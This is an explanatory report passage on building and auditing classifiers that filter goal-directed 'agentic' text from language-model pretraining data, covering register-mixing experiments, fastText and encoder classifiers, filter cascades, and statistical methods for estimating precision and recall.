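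Myntti and colleagues trained separate models on individual registers. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. They then trained models on equal mixes of registers, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The table gives average scores on nine tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and SIQA.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered HPLT 2.0 | 45.7% |
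| How-to text only | 44.7% |
| Narrative only | 44.1% |
| Discussion forums only | 43.1% |
| How-to, mixed how-to and informational pages, descriptions | 46.6% |
| The same, plus opinion | 47.5% |
| The same, plus opinion and narrative | 47.2% |
| The same, plus opinion, narrative and discussion | 46.4% |

The model trained only on how-to text beat almost all the other single-register models on PIQA and HellaSwag, but it was among the worst on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The narrative model did well on questions about social situations and about which person a pronoun refers to, but it barely beat guessing on the harder of two science tests. In the best combination, half the text came from how-to pages or pages that both instruct and inform, compared with about 6% of the original collection.

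These results suggest that removing some agentic text would harm the model less than removing the rest. The best combination left out narrative and discussion, and adding them lowered the score. Those two registers contain about 30% of the tokens and many of the stories and troubleshooting threads that a filter would target. However, each addition also left less room for instructions and descriptions. The combination may have done better than unfiltered text partly because it also left out advertisements and machine translations, which produced two of the three weakest models. It kept opinion pages, which include reviews and blogs, where people often describe what they tried. Myntti and colleagues trained only one model per mixture, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

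Removing one format and leaving everything else unchanged would be closer to what a filter does, but neither team tried this. They also didn't test whether the models could plan, negotiate or use software. The models are tiny by 2026 standards, and a larger one might recover a missing skill from other text.

### Procedures and reasoning

Procedural text may also teach a model to reason about subjects that have nothing to do with cooking or repairs. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the documents behind the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They couldn't retrain the models without each document in turn, so they estimated the effect of giving a document more weight in training:

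influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L(x, θ) is the model's error when predicting document x, f measures how well the model predicts a particular answer, and H describes the curvature of the training error around the current parameters. The last two terms, H⁻¹ and ∇L, estimate how extra weight on the document would shift the parameters. The first term converts that shift into a change in f.

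The researchers applied this to 5 million pretraining documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions, which involved doing simple arithmetic, finding the slope of a line or solving a linear equation. Documents that helped with one slope question tended to help with others that had different numbers. This was mostly not true of factual questions. The answer to a factual question appeared in its 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. The answer to a reasoning question appeared about 7% of the time for the smaller model and never for the larger one. The most influential documents for reasoning questions often showed a method instead. Code or mathematics for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for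 all 20 with the larger one.

This evidence is limited to three simple kinds of mathematics and a small sample of the training data, and the scores are estimates. When the researchers removed the most influential documents from fine-tuning data, accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random, but they didn't repeat this test for pretraining.

Many of the influential documents would also survive an agentic-content filter. A formula for the slope of a line has no actor and records no choices, so neither the narrow nor the broad definition would remove it. A worked sum lists someone's steps, but the rules of arithmetic predict those steps as well as any goal does. A filter is more likely to remove documents that record someone looking for a solution. Ruis and colleagues found that pages from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared among the documents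 that most influenced reasoning about ten times as often as chance would predict. Such forums make up only 0.8% of WebOrganizer's corpus, but the combined mix raised their share to 2.8%. Their users often describe what they tried and what happened, so even a narrow filter would remove some of these pages, which models seem to learn a lot from.

### The trade-off

A broad definition would remove much of the text that connects actions to their results. It would exclude a news report about a town that raised its flood wall and stayed dry, because the report contains a goal, and the model would lose the report's information about flood walls. Adding procedural text to the list would also remove recipes and repair guides, and the experiments on formats suggest that the model's practical reasoning would decline first.

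The narrow definition avoids most of this damage because it leaves most of the suspect text in the corpus. At the midpoints of the ranges in the first table, 45% of the corpus shows somebody acting on a goal, and the narrow definition would remove 9% of the corpus. About 40% of the remaining text would still show somebody acting on a goal. This matters more to a developer worried about a tendency, which a model might learn from descriptions alone, than to one who wants to reduce a skill.

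A developer could also use different definitions for different formats, such as the broad one for stories and forum chatter and the narrow one for tutorials and technical questions. This would fit the evidence on test scores, but the model would lose much of the text in which people explain what they want, and only one of the tests, SIQA, directly covers social situations.

### If the model only has to predict

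Someone who wants a predictor and not an assistant might accept these losses. A model that estimates the strength of a new alloy doesn't need to negotiate or plan a career, and its developer may not care if it does worse on questions about people. Even a large drop in practical skill could be acceptable if the filtering made the model less likely to pursue goals, though no experiment has shown that this kind of filtering has that effect.

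This reply is weaker when the predictions concern people or plans. HellaSwag tests whether a model can predict how an everyday activity continues, and a model that is worse at this will probably be worse at judging whether a plan will work. The Scientist AI would have to make that judgment when vetting other systems' plans.

Filtering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary web text. Wettig and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, on text from the original corpus. It rose from 12.1 to 14.7 when they trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection, even though test scores improved. A filter for agentic content would probably also raise perplexity, mainly on text about people pursuing goals.

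Other data might restore some of the lost reasoning. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that a short initial round of training on abstract, structured data improved a model's later training on language, code and mathematics. "Procedural" here refers to data generated by simple algorithms, not to how-to guides. Such data contains no people or plans, so a developer could add it without adding demonstrations of human behaviour. But the experiments used it in addition to ordinary text, not as a replacement, and a model could not learn practical facts from it, such as that milk thins batter.

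## How is a classifier for agentic content built?

Running a large language model on billions of documents would cost too much, so developers usually have it label a sample and then train a small classifier on those labels, as Johnson and colleagues did with NarraBERT. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a widely copied example. Llama-3-70B rated 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and the developers trained a small classifier on 410,000 of the ratings and ran it on 15 trillion tokens.

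### Labelling a sample

The first step is to turn the definition into a prompt for the large model. For the narrow definition, the prompt could use the annotators' four questions. Prompts usually need several rounds of revision. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash sort passages by school level because they wanted a model that knew nothing taught after the fifth grade of American schools. They used software to rewrite their prompts and took a majority vote across the versions. Adding two labelled examples per level doubled the cost without improving accuracy. Giving more weight to Gemini's most confident votes didn't help either.

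The next step is to choose texts to label. A random sample of the web contains very few shell logs or agent trajectories, so developers often start from seed examples or an existing classifier. *How2Everything* (2026) used WebOrganizer's format classifier to select 980,000 tutorials, spread evenly over 14 topics, and extracted 351,162 procedures from them. Developers looking for demonstrations could sample blogs and forums in the same way. Without a balance of topics, the classifier may learn to label text as agentic just because it is about computers.

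Some developers skip the labelling and train a classifier to distinguish a set of good examples from random web pages. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that such a classifier gives its highest scores to text that is unlike most of the web, which may not closely resemble the examples. If the examples were agent logs, the classifier might give high scores to any text with unusual formatting. If the narrow definition covers 9% of the web, about 9% of the random pages would also be wrongly labelled "not agentic", because they contain or consist of demonstrations.

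*TBDFiltering* reduces the number of documents that a large model has to label. It groups similar documents into a tree of clusters, and the model labels a few from each. If nearly all of them get the same label, the method applies that label to the whole cluster. Otherwise, it splits the cluster and repeats the process. This works well when similar documents tend to share a label. It would probably reduce labeling less for agentic content, because a cluster of pages about routers may contain demonstrations, instructions and advertisements.

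The developer then checks the large model against a gold set. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reports that people who rated 100 pages using FineWeb's prompt scored them an average of 0.77 points lower than Llama did on the six-level scale. The gap may be smaller on ordinary pages, because these were pages on which a classifier was easily swayed by style. FineWeb's own check could not have revealed a gap between Llama and human raters, because it compared the small classifier with another 50,000 of Llama's ratings.

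The errors of the two models can add up. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for harmful web pages. A prompted GPT-4 model found 79% of the toxic pages in a gold set of 491, and a small classifier found 81% of the pages that the prompted model had labelled toxic in a different test set. If the classifier also finds 81% of the pages that both people and the prompted model would call toxic, and none that the prompted model missed, its true recall is about 64%.

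### fastText and encoders

*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) calls fastText the prevailing choice for filtering pretraining data. It learns a list of numbers, called a vector, for each word and each n-gram (a sequence of words, often up to three). To classify a document, it averages the vectors of everything in it and applies a simple formula to the average. *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) proves that a classifier with N classes needs only N numbers per word. With two classes only the difference between the numbers matters, so the calculation reduces to

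P(agentic) = σ( (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ )

Here n is the number of words and n-grams in the document, sᵢ is the fixed weight of each, and σ converts the average into a number between 0 and 1. The word "click" therefore has the same weight in every document. Shuffling the sentences of the router thread would preserve nearly all its words and three-word sequences, so fastText would give it almost the same score. But the thread would no longer be a demonstration, because the repairs would no longer follow from the results of earlier ones.

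An encoder such as ModernBERT is a small transformer, the same type of neural network as a large language model. It represents each word in the context of the others, so it can in principle connect a locked door in one sentence with a search for the key in the next. Developers either fine-tune the encoder on the labels or, as FineWeb's developers did, leave it unchanged and train only a final layer. Wettig and colleagues trained WebOrganizer's classifiers on a million labels from one model and then on 80,000 from a much larger one.

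Encoders accept text only up to a fixed length, 512 tokens for FineWeb's classifier and 8,192 for WebOrganizer's. When Mendu and colleagues doubled their limit from 512 to 1,024, recall rose from 79% to 81%. The limit could matter more for demonstrations, since a writer may state a goal long before acting on it.

In the table, the times for a billion documents are calculated from speeds reported in *MoganBERT-TR* (2026), a project to filter Turkish web text. The figures for 15 trillion tokens come from *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025). The prices come from *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026), which used short texts, so web pages would cost more.

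| | fastText | Fine-tuned encoder | Prompted large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents per second | About 8,880 | About 96.5 | Not reported |
| Time for a billion documents | 31 hours | 120 days | Not reported |
| Processing 15 trillion tokens | 1,000 hours on 80 CPUs | 6,000 hours of H100 GPU time | Not reported |
| Price per million short texts | Not reported | $7 to $11 | $463 to $2,702 |

Li and colleagues estimated that labelling all 6.95 billion documents in FineWeb-Edu with their Gemini prompts would cost about $46 million. A large laboratory can manage the computation for an encoder by spreading it over many machines, but fastText needs so little computation that a small team can rerun it after every change to the definition.

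Simple fastText filters can miss many target pages or select too many others, even when the target has its own vocabulary. *Essential-Web v1.0* tested two on pages from websites that people had identified as being about code or mathematics. The code filter found 25.2% of the code pages. The mathematics filter found 98.5% of the mathematics pages at a low threshold, but it also selected 47.9% of the crawl, all of which would be discarded if the filter were used for removal. Filtering by a large model's labels found 98.0% of the mathematics pages while selecting 0.5% of the crawl. More careful training would probably improve the fastText filters.

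More labels also help. In *MoganBERT-TR*, a fastText model trained on about 6,000 documents gave the right score on a six-level scale about 54% of the time, while an encoder trained on the same labels was right 70.7% of the time. The developers then trained a new fastText model on 480,000 of the encoder's decisions to keep or discard text, and it agreed with the encoder on 94.4% of new documents. Part of the improvement comes from the easier, yes-or-no question. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes replacing WebOrganizer's topic classifier with fastText in a similar way. Its developers didn't sort pages by format, so this doesn't show whether fastText could copy a judgement that depends less on vocabulary than topic does.

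Style can inflate encoders' scores, too. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. All three encoder classifiers they tested gave the new versions higher average scores, and between 5% and 7% of the pages moved from below the usual threshold to above it. An agentic-content classifier might similarly learn to give higher scores to text that uses "I" and the past tense. A developer could test this by rewriting the tenant's story about the deposit as a dry case report with the same choices and checking whether the score changes.

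### Hephaestus

Two projects have built classifiers to collect text that is close to agentic content. In *Hephaestus*, Jiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) wanted pretraining data that would make models better agents. They started with documentation for software tools and with trajectories from more than 60 public repositories. They then retrieved the web pages whose numerical representations were most similar to those of these seed documents, which gave them about 200 billion tokens.

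Much of this was irrelevant, so Claude 3 Sonnet labelled 71,473 samples as "Agent" or "General". The prompt defined "Agent" as documentation for a tool, or text describing a sequence of actions or steps "to achieve a goal". About 53% of the samples were labelled "Agent". Jiang and colleagues trained fastText on the labels, ranked the remaining pages by score and kept the highest-scoring ones, which cut the 200 billion tokens to 80 billion.

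On 20,000 samples labelled by the same Claude model, the classifier had a precision of 83.42% and a recall of 91.33%. The recall figure excludes relevant pages that the search never retrieved. The results imply that the classifier marked about 51% of the test samples as "Agent", whereas the filter kept only 40% of the tokens. The final cutoff may therefore have been stricter than the one tested, with a lower recall, although differences in document length could also explain the gap.

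The precision wouldn't carry over to ordinary web text either. The reported figures are consistent only if about 47% of the test samples were agent data. If the classifier made errors at the same rates on a corpus where only 9% of the text was agent data, its precision would be 36%. It might do somewhat better, because pages that look nothing like agent data are easier to reject than the ones the search retrieved.

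The researchers' examples of good retrieved data include "The Cardboard Kitchen", a tutorial that explains in six steps how to make a toy kitchen out of boxes. It fits the prompt because it lists steps towards a goal. Under the narrow definition, however, it is procedural text, which a filter for demonstrations should not flag.

Jiang and colleagues give an example of a mistake, a page from the radio station 99ROCK that fastText labelled "Agent". The page tells listeners how to tune in by radio, computer, phone or smart speaker. Jiang and colleagues blame terms such as "iOS", "App" and "Google Play", which is plausible given how fastText works. But the page also tells people to enable a feature on their smart speaker and then say a command to start the station, so it describes using a tool and following a short sequence of steps. The label is at least arguable under the wording of the prompt.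 The page is a good candidate for a gold set because annotators would have to decide whether a few instructions make a promotional page count as agentic.

After the same fine-tuning, a model trained on the Hephaestus corpus scored 70.78 on a test of calling software tools, compared with 62.12 for the model it was based on. The corpus also included the curated seed data, so this comparison doesn't show how much the web pages contributed.

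### AgentTrek

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentTrek*, looked for a narrower kind of text, tutorials on using websites, applications and operating systems that an AI agent could follow. They began with 20.8 billion entries from the web corpus RedPajama. Their rules selected pages of 200 to 5,000 words in which keywords such as "click", "menu" and "Windows" appeared at least 20 times in total, with at least four different keywords present. The rules also favoured web addresses containing phrases like "how-to". On 285 samples that people had labelled, this step found 92.69% of the tutorials.

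| Stage | Entries left | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 20.8 billion | |
| Keyword rules | 68.8 million | Recall 92.69% |
| fastText | 18.8 million | F1 89.5% |

GPT-4o mini labelled 90,000 of the surviving entries by whether each described a task and gave clear steps for doing it on a screen. Its labels had an F1 of 88.5% when compared with human labels. A fastText model trained on GPT-4o mini's labels had an F1 of 89.5% on held-out entries, and filtering with it reduced the collection to 18.8 million entries.

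The keyword rules removed 99.7% of the corpus before any model processed it, which kept the project affordable. A similar filter seems impossible for demonstrations in general, because a story about a break-in and a thread about a sick tomato plant share no keywords. A third project, in which Xu and colleagues converted web passages into tool-use conversations, also restricted its search to machines and software. None of the three projects' prompts includes a question about whether anyone in the text makes a choice, so the resulting classifiers would flag many manuals and miss most stories and negotiations.

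### How recall falls in a cascade

A cascade is a series of filters in which each one only sees what the previous one passed on. If Rᵢ is the share of the relevant text reaching stage i that the stage passes on, the recall of the whole cascade is

R = R₁ · R₂ · … · R_k

AgentTrek's overall recall depends on the recall of its fastText stage, but AgentTrek reports only an F1 of 89.5% for that stage. This F1 is consistent with any recall from 81% (with perfect precision) to 100%. Multiplying by 92.69% gives an overall recall between 75% and 93%, before counting tutorials that GPT-4o mini mislabelled. If fastText's precision and recall were equal, overall recall would be 83%.

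Losing a sixth of the tutorials hardly matters to someone collecting them, because 18.8 million remain. But if someone used the same cascade to remove tutorials, that sixth would stay in the training data. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* carried the same risk, because any dangerous document without the listed words never reached the classifier.

The remedy is to let each stage remove text on its own. Suppose 100,000 of a million documents are agentic, and three classifiers have recalls of 93%, 90% and 90%. Suppose also that each classifier wrongly flags 3% of the other 900,000 documents, and that their errors are independent.

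| | Remove if all three flag it | Remove if any one flags it |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic documents left in | 24,670 | 70 |
| Other documents removed | 24 | 78,594 |

In practice the errors wouldn't be independent. Three classifiers trained on labels from the same large model would tend to miss whatever that model missed, so the residual would be far larger than 70. Adding a classifier with a different origin, such as a set of rules for log formats, would help more than adding another encoder.

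Running every classifier on every document gives up the compute savings of a cascade. As a compromise, the developer can use fastText to remove documents with very high scores and keep those with very low scores, then run an encoder only on the rest. If the encoder is 90 times slower and processes 20% of the corpus, the total compute is about a fifth of what it would take to run the encoder on everything. The low cut-off needs the most care, because documents below it stay in the corpus without the encoder checking them.

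### Building for removal

Most published filters are designed for purposes other than removing agentic content, so they are built to avoid different errors. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), for example, describes a classifier for low-quality lines of text whose developers would rather keep a bad line than drop a good one. Someone removing agentic content would usually rather drop some non-agentic text than keep agentic text.

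A simple calculation shows how this affects the threshold. Let p be the probability that a passage is agentic, M the harm from leaving an agentic passage in the corpus, and W the harm from removing a passage that should stay. Removing it is better on average when p · M is greater than (1 − p) · W, which means

p > W / (W + M)

If a developer filtering out agentic content considers a miss ten times as bad as an unnecessary removal, they should remove every passage that scores above 0.09. Someone collecting agentic content who considers wrongly adding a passage ten times as bad as missing one should keep only those above 0.91. Both can use the same classifier, but only if its scores match actual frequencies, so that about 9% of passages scoring 0.09 are agentic. Training on a sample in which half the examples are agentic, as in Hephaestus, makes scores on ordinary web text too high unless the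 developer corrects them.

Changing the threshold doesn't correct bad labels. The Hephaestus prompt ends with "If you are unsure, please respond with 'General'". That works for collecting agentic text, when the developer wants clean examples and has plenty to choose from. But a large model would be most unsure about passages that imply a goal without stating one, such as the woman putting her lamps on a timer before a flight. These would all become negative examples, and the small classifier would learn to let similar passages through. With an "unclear" label, the developer can instead count those passages as agentic, leave them out of the training data or have people read them.

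Li and colleagues did the opposite: when their votes tied, they assigned the passage the higher school level, which made it more likely to be removed. They also tried shifting other predictions upwards whenever the classifier gave the higher levels enough probability. This reduced the amount of advanced material that got through, but it also reduced accuracy so much that they dropped the idea.

The rest of Li and colleagues' system shows that a strict filter can discard much of the text it should keep. A document had to pass four filters in turn: a test based on the age at which people learn its words, fastText, ModernBERT, and a check for mathematical symbols. On textbook passages and recommended reading, the system removed everything above the fifth grade. On a second collection, it let through 2.48% of 6,000 more advanced passages, and only three of the passages it let through clearly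 contained ideas taught later. But it kept just 35% to 42% of the material that belonged in the corpus, and the passages it kept were shorter and simpler than those it wrongly removed. This loss was acceptable because about 100 billion tokens remained and they needed only 80 billion.

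## How can precision and recall be measured on billions of documents?

Developers often test a filter on a labelled sample in which about half the documents belong to the category. Agentic text may be much rarer on the web, so the precision they measure can be far higher than the filter's precision there.

### From a balanced test to the web

The Hephaestus classifier for agent data shows how large the drop can be. Jiang and colleagues report a precision of 83.42%, a recall of 91.33% and an accuracy of 87.46%, which together imply that the share of agent data in the test samples, π, was about 47%.

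1. The classifier found 91.33% of the agent data, so true positives make up 0.9133π of the samples and false negatives make up 0.0867π.
2. True positives are 83.42% of everything the classifier flagged, so it flagged 0.9133π / 0.8342, or 1.0948π. Subtracting the true positives leaves 0.1815π false positives.
3. The two kinds of error add up to 0.2682π. An accuracy of 87.46% means that errors make up 12.54% of the samples, so π is 0.1254 / 0.2682, or about 47%.
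4. False positives are therefore 8.5% of all samples, and other text is 53%. Dividing one by the other gives a false-positive rate of about 16%.

Recall r describes only agentic text and the false-positive rate f describes only other text, so neither depends directly on how common agentic text is. Precision does:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

At a prevalence of 5%, this gives

0.9133 · 0.05 / (0.9133 · 0.05 + 0.1594 · 0.95) ≈ 0.23

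The table applies the same error rates to a billion documents.

| Prevalence | Documents flagged | Agentic documents among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% (the test sample) | 512 million | 427 million | 83% |
| 20% | 310 million | 183 million | 59% |
| 5% | 197 million | 46 million | 23% |
| 1% | 167 million | 9 million | 5% |

The classifier's false-positive rate would have to fall from 16% to about 1% to keep precision at 83% when prevalence is 5%. Ordinary web pages are probably easier to reject than the test samples were, but measuring how much easier would require labelling some of those web pages.

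### Sampling what the filter removes

Measuring precision directly takes fairly little work. The developer picks documents at random from those the filter removed, has people label them, and counts how many are agentic. If 750 out of 1,000 are, precision is 75%, give or take about three percentage points. That margin is the same whether the filter removed a million documents or a hundred million.

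Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) checked a safety classifier this way in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They needed to find harmful pretraining documents so that they could insert short reflections on values into them and into an equal amount of benign text. The classifier scored about 500 million documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). They then had Claude Opus 4.6 re-score 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe. Claude confirmed only 2.7% as severe and rated 61% as benign. Typical false alarms were domain-registration records, search-engine spam, safety data sheets and source code. Claude also lowered the scores of 85% of the documents rated 3 and 98% of those rated 4.

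This low precision did little harm in their project, because a false positive only meant that a benign page received a reflection. A filter using the same classifier would have deleted those pages. The labels came from another model, so a human audit could give somewhat different figures.

The audit also gives a little evidence about missed documents. Claude judged three of 1,000 documents rated 3 or 4 to be severe. Those two scores cover 3.7% of the corpus, compared with 1.0% for score 5. If the 1,000 were a representative mix, severe documents rated 3 or 4 make up about 0.011% of the corpus, and severe documents rated 5 make up about 0.027%. Removing only the documents rated 5 would then miss at least 29% of the severe ones, though an estimate based on three documents is very rough.

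Minder and colleagues did not sample the documents rated 0 to 2, which make up 95% of the corpus. They note that the audit therefore doesn't measure how many severe documents the ratings missed there. If just one in 5,000 of those documents were severe, removing everything rated 5 would catch less than half of the severe text.

### Why recall is harder

To measure recall, a developer has to look for agentic documents among those that passed the filter. Labelling more removed documents doesn't help, as *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves. Even if a developer labelled every removed document, the labels would be the same whether none or all of the passed documents were agentic, so they can't put a useful limit on the number of misses.

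Lawyers have the same problem when they search a company's files for evidence. Software picks out the documents that look relevant, and nobody reads the rest. To check the result, the lawyers label a random sample of the unread documents. The share that is relevant is called elusion, and the check is called an elusion test.

If the sample contains no agentic documents, the developer can still only conclude that they are rare. When a share q of the passed documents is agentic, a random sample of n contains none with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

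q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 documents, the bound is about 0.1%. If a billion documents passed the filter, up to about a million could be agentic, even though the sample contained none.

If the filter missed at most a million agentic documents, the lower bound on its recall depends on how many it removed. The bound is 98% if it removed 50 million, 83% if it removed 5 million, and 33% if it removed 500,000. The same clean sample is therefore weaker evidence of high recall when the category is rarer.

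A sample of the documents that pass a real filter would usually include some agentic documents. Suppose 15 of the 3,000 sampled documents are agentic, a rate of 0.5%. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.28% to 0.82%, or 2.8 to 8.2 million agentic documents among a billion that passed. If the filter removed 45 million agentic documents, its recall is between 85% and 94%.

In practice, the number of agentic documents removed also has to be estimated, so the developer needs to label a sample of the documents the filter removed and a sample of those it kept. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example in which a search selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. People label 500 of the selected sentences and find 100 relevant, then label 300 of the other 70,000 and find none. With 95% confidence that both bounds hold, the search selected at least 4,983 relevant sentences and missed at most 853,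 so its recall is at least 85%. If one of the 300 had been relevant, the upper bound on misses would have risen to 1,287 and the lower bound on recall would have fallen to 79%.

Very strong guarantees require many labels. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that ruling out m or more misses among N passed documents takes a number of labels proportional to N/m, even if the auditor chooses each document based on earlier labels. A simple random audit needs about 300,000 labels, all negative, to show that fewer than 10,000 agentic documents remain among a billion. No other method can do much better if its guarantee must hold wherever the missed documents are.

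### Common mistakes in elusion tests

Lawyers often check a document search with a sample of about 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules for Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces this habit to a calculation that 2,399 documents are enough to estimate elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, to within two percentage points. For a pretraining corpus, two points would be 20 million documents in a billion. Grossman and Cormack (2021) warn in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* that the margin of error for recall is several times larger than the one people quote for such a sample. A sample of this size can reveal a serious failure, but it can't guarantee that the search succeeded.

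They also warn against letting labellers know whether the filter passed or removed a document. They compare labellers who know this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from people who knew the answers. A labeller who knows that a page passed may read it less suspiciously, so the developer should mix passed and removed documents and hide the scores.

The developer must also finish the classifier before looking at the labels. If the audit shows that the classifier missed shell logs and the developer retrains it to catch them, testing the new version on the same sample will make it look better than it is. The developer can use the old labels to guide the retraining but must test the new version on a fresh sample.

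That sample should come from the text the model will actually train on, including anything that an earlier keyword search let through.

### Using scores to find the misses

A random sample wastes most of its labels on pages that obviously aren't agentic. Stratified sampling reduces the waste by dividing the passed documents into groups, usually by classifier score, and sampling each group separately. If group s contains N_s documents, and k_s of the n_s documents sampled from it are agentic, the estimated number of misses is

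M = Σ_s N_s · k_s / n_s

The following invented example divides a billion passed documents into three groups and samples 1,000 from each.

| Classifier score | Documents | Agentic in sample | Estimated misses | 
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.50 | 50 million | 60 | 3 million |
| 0.05 to 0.20 | 150 million | 5 | 750,000 |
| Below 0.05 | 800 million | 0 | 0 |

The developer has found 65 missed documents, whereas a uniform sample of 3,000 would contain about 11 if the estimated total of 3.75 million is right. The extra examples make the estimate for the upper groups more precise and show what the classifier gets wrong. But the bottom group could still contain 2.4 million agentic documents, because finding none in a sample of 1,000 only limits the rate to 0.3%. Using most of the labels on high-scoring documents would make this uncertainty worse.

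Importance sampling replaces the groups with a separate probability for each document. If a single draw picks document i with probability p_i, and y_i is 1 for an agentic document and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n draws is

M = (1/n) Σ_i y_i / p_i

Dividing by p_i corrects for picking suspicious documents more often. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) use this method to estimate how often Pinterest users see posts that break the rules. They make a post's chance of selection proportional to its views and its risk score, and add a small constant to the score so that every post can be selected. Including the risk score increased the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. A developer filtering text could replace views with token counts, since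 longer documents contribute more to training.

Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a violation with a low score then gets a very large weight. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) describes a method that adjusts the probabilities after each batch of labels, which helps when the original scores are poor.

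Both methods work best when the missed documents have fairly high scores. A classifier that has never learned to recognise shell logs may score them all near zero, and then the sample will contain few or none of them. The estimate is still right on average across many samples, but the estimate from a single audit could look precise and be far too low. Scores from a different type of classifier would give some protection.

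### Planted documents and second classifiers

Another approach is to put documents that people already know are agentic into the corpus and count how many the filter removes:

estimated recall = planted documents removed / planted documents

Planting documents takes little effort and works even when agentic text is very rare. However, the planted documents may be easier to recognise than agentic documents on the web. Mendu and colleagues tested a prompt for finding potentially harmful pages on about 200 pages they had collected while working out their categories, partly through search engines. The prompt caught all of them, but pages found by searching for a topic are likely to mention it plainly. Even if the pages had been a random sample of harmful pages, the result would only show that recall was probably above 98.5%.

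They used this first prompt to select about 50,000 of a million web pages, and drew most of their 491-page gold set from that selection. Harmful pages that the prompt missed were very unlikely to reach the gold set, so the recall they later measured on it may be too high.

Planted documents are better for narrow questions, such as whether a filter still recognises a troubleshooting thread after someone rewrites it as a formal report. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to turn such a test into a guarantee, but the guarantee covers only the kind of rewriting the developer chose in advance.

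Capture-recapture avoids the need to collect examples. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. A developer can use two classifiers as the two catches. If A finds a agentic documents, B finds b, and c of them are the same, then

estimated total = a · b / c

estimated recall of A = c / b

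People must first check samples of the flagged documents to keep false positives out of the counts. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a related estimator to document review. In simulations, it worked well for deciding when reviewers could stop.

The formulas assume that A's chance of finding a document doesn't depend on whether B found it. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 agentic documents, and neither classifier can recognise 200 of them, perhaps because they are logs. Of the other 800, A finds 720, B finds 600, and both find the same 540. The estimated total is 720 · 600 / 540, or 800, which leaves out the 200 documents that neither can recognise. A's estimated recall is therefore 90%, but its true recall is 72%. Classifiers trained on labels from the same large model are especially likely to miss the same documents.

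### When the labels are wrong

All these methods depend on correct labels. If people recognise only some of the agentic documents they read, the developer should divide the upper bound from an elusion test by the share they recognise. In an earlier example, annotators found about 77% of agentic passages. At that rate, the upper bound of a million missed documents becomes 1.3 million.

Labelling hundreds of thousands of passed documents by hand would be expensive, so a developer may have a large language model do it. The Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed for disease screening, adjusts the result for the model's mistakes. Here r and f are the recall and false-positive rate of the model doing the labelling. If θ is the true share of agentic documents, the model will label a share

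p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

as agentic. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

Suppose a model has a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and labels 1.4% of the passed documents as agentic. The corrected share is 0.004 / 0.84, or about 0.48%, which is 4.8 million documents in a billion. But if the false-positive rate is really 0.7%, the estimate rises to 8.3 million, and if it is 1.3%, the estimate falls to 1.2 million.

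People would have to label about 4,200 non-agentic documents to measure a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.3 points. The direct elusion test uses only 3,000 labels and gives a more precise answer. In a more extreme case from Dobi and colleagues, 0.1% of posts break a rule, so a false-positive rate of just 0.1% means that about half of the apparent violations are false.

The correction can also fail completely. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language models that check other AI systems' work, the checking model reported no defects in a batch where people had confirmed 23. With no reported defects, the formula gives an estimate of zero or less. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a classifier with an estimated false-positive rate of 3.2% (three mistakes in 94 cases) and sets the corrected share to zero whenever the classifier flags less than 3.2%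 of items. A developer using the same classifier to check a filter would often estimate zero misses even if the filter had let through millions of agentic documents.

A method in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) avoids dividing by r − f, which makes the Rogan-Gladen estimate unstable when the two rates are close. It starts from the share that people label as agentic in a small random sample, h. It then compares the share that the model labels as agentic in a much larger sample, p_large, with the share it labels as agentic in the small one, p_small:

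θ = h + λ(p_large − p_small)

The number λ controls how much weight the model's labels get. If the model's labels barely correlate with people's, λ should be close to zero, and the result is the human estimate. The method therefore can't make up for people labelling too few documents to find any misses.

### Testing a classifier against its own teacher

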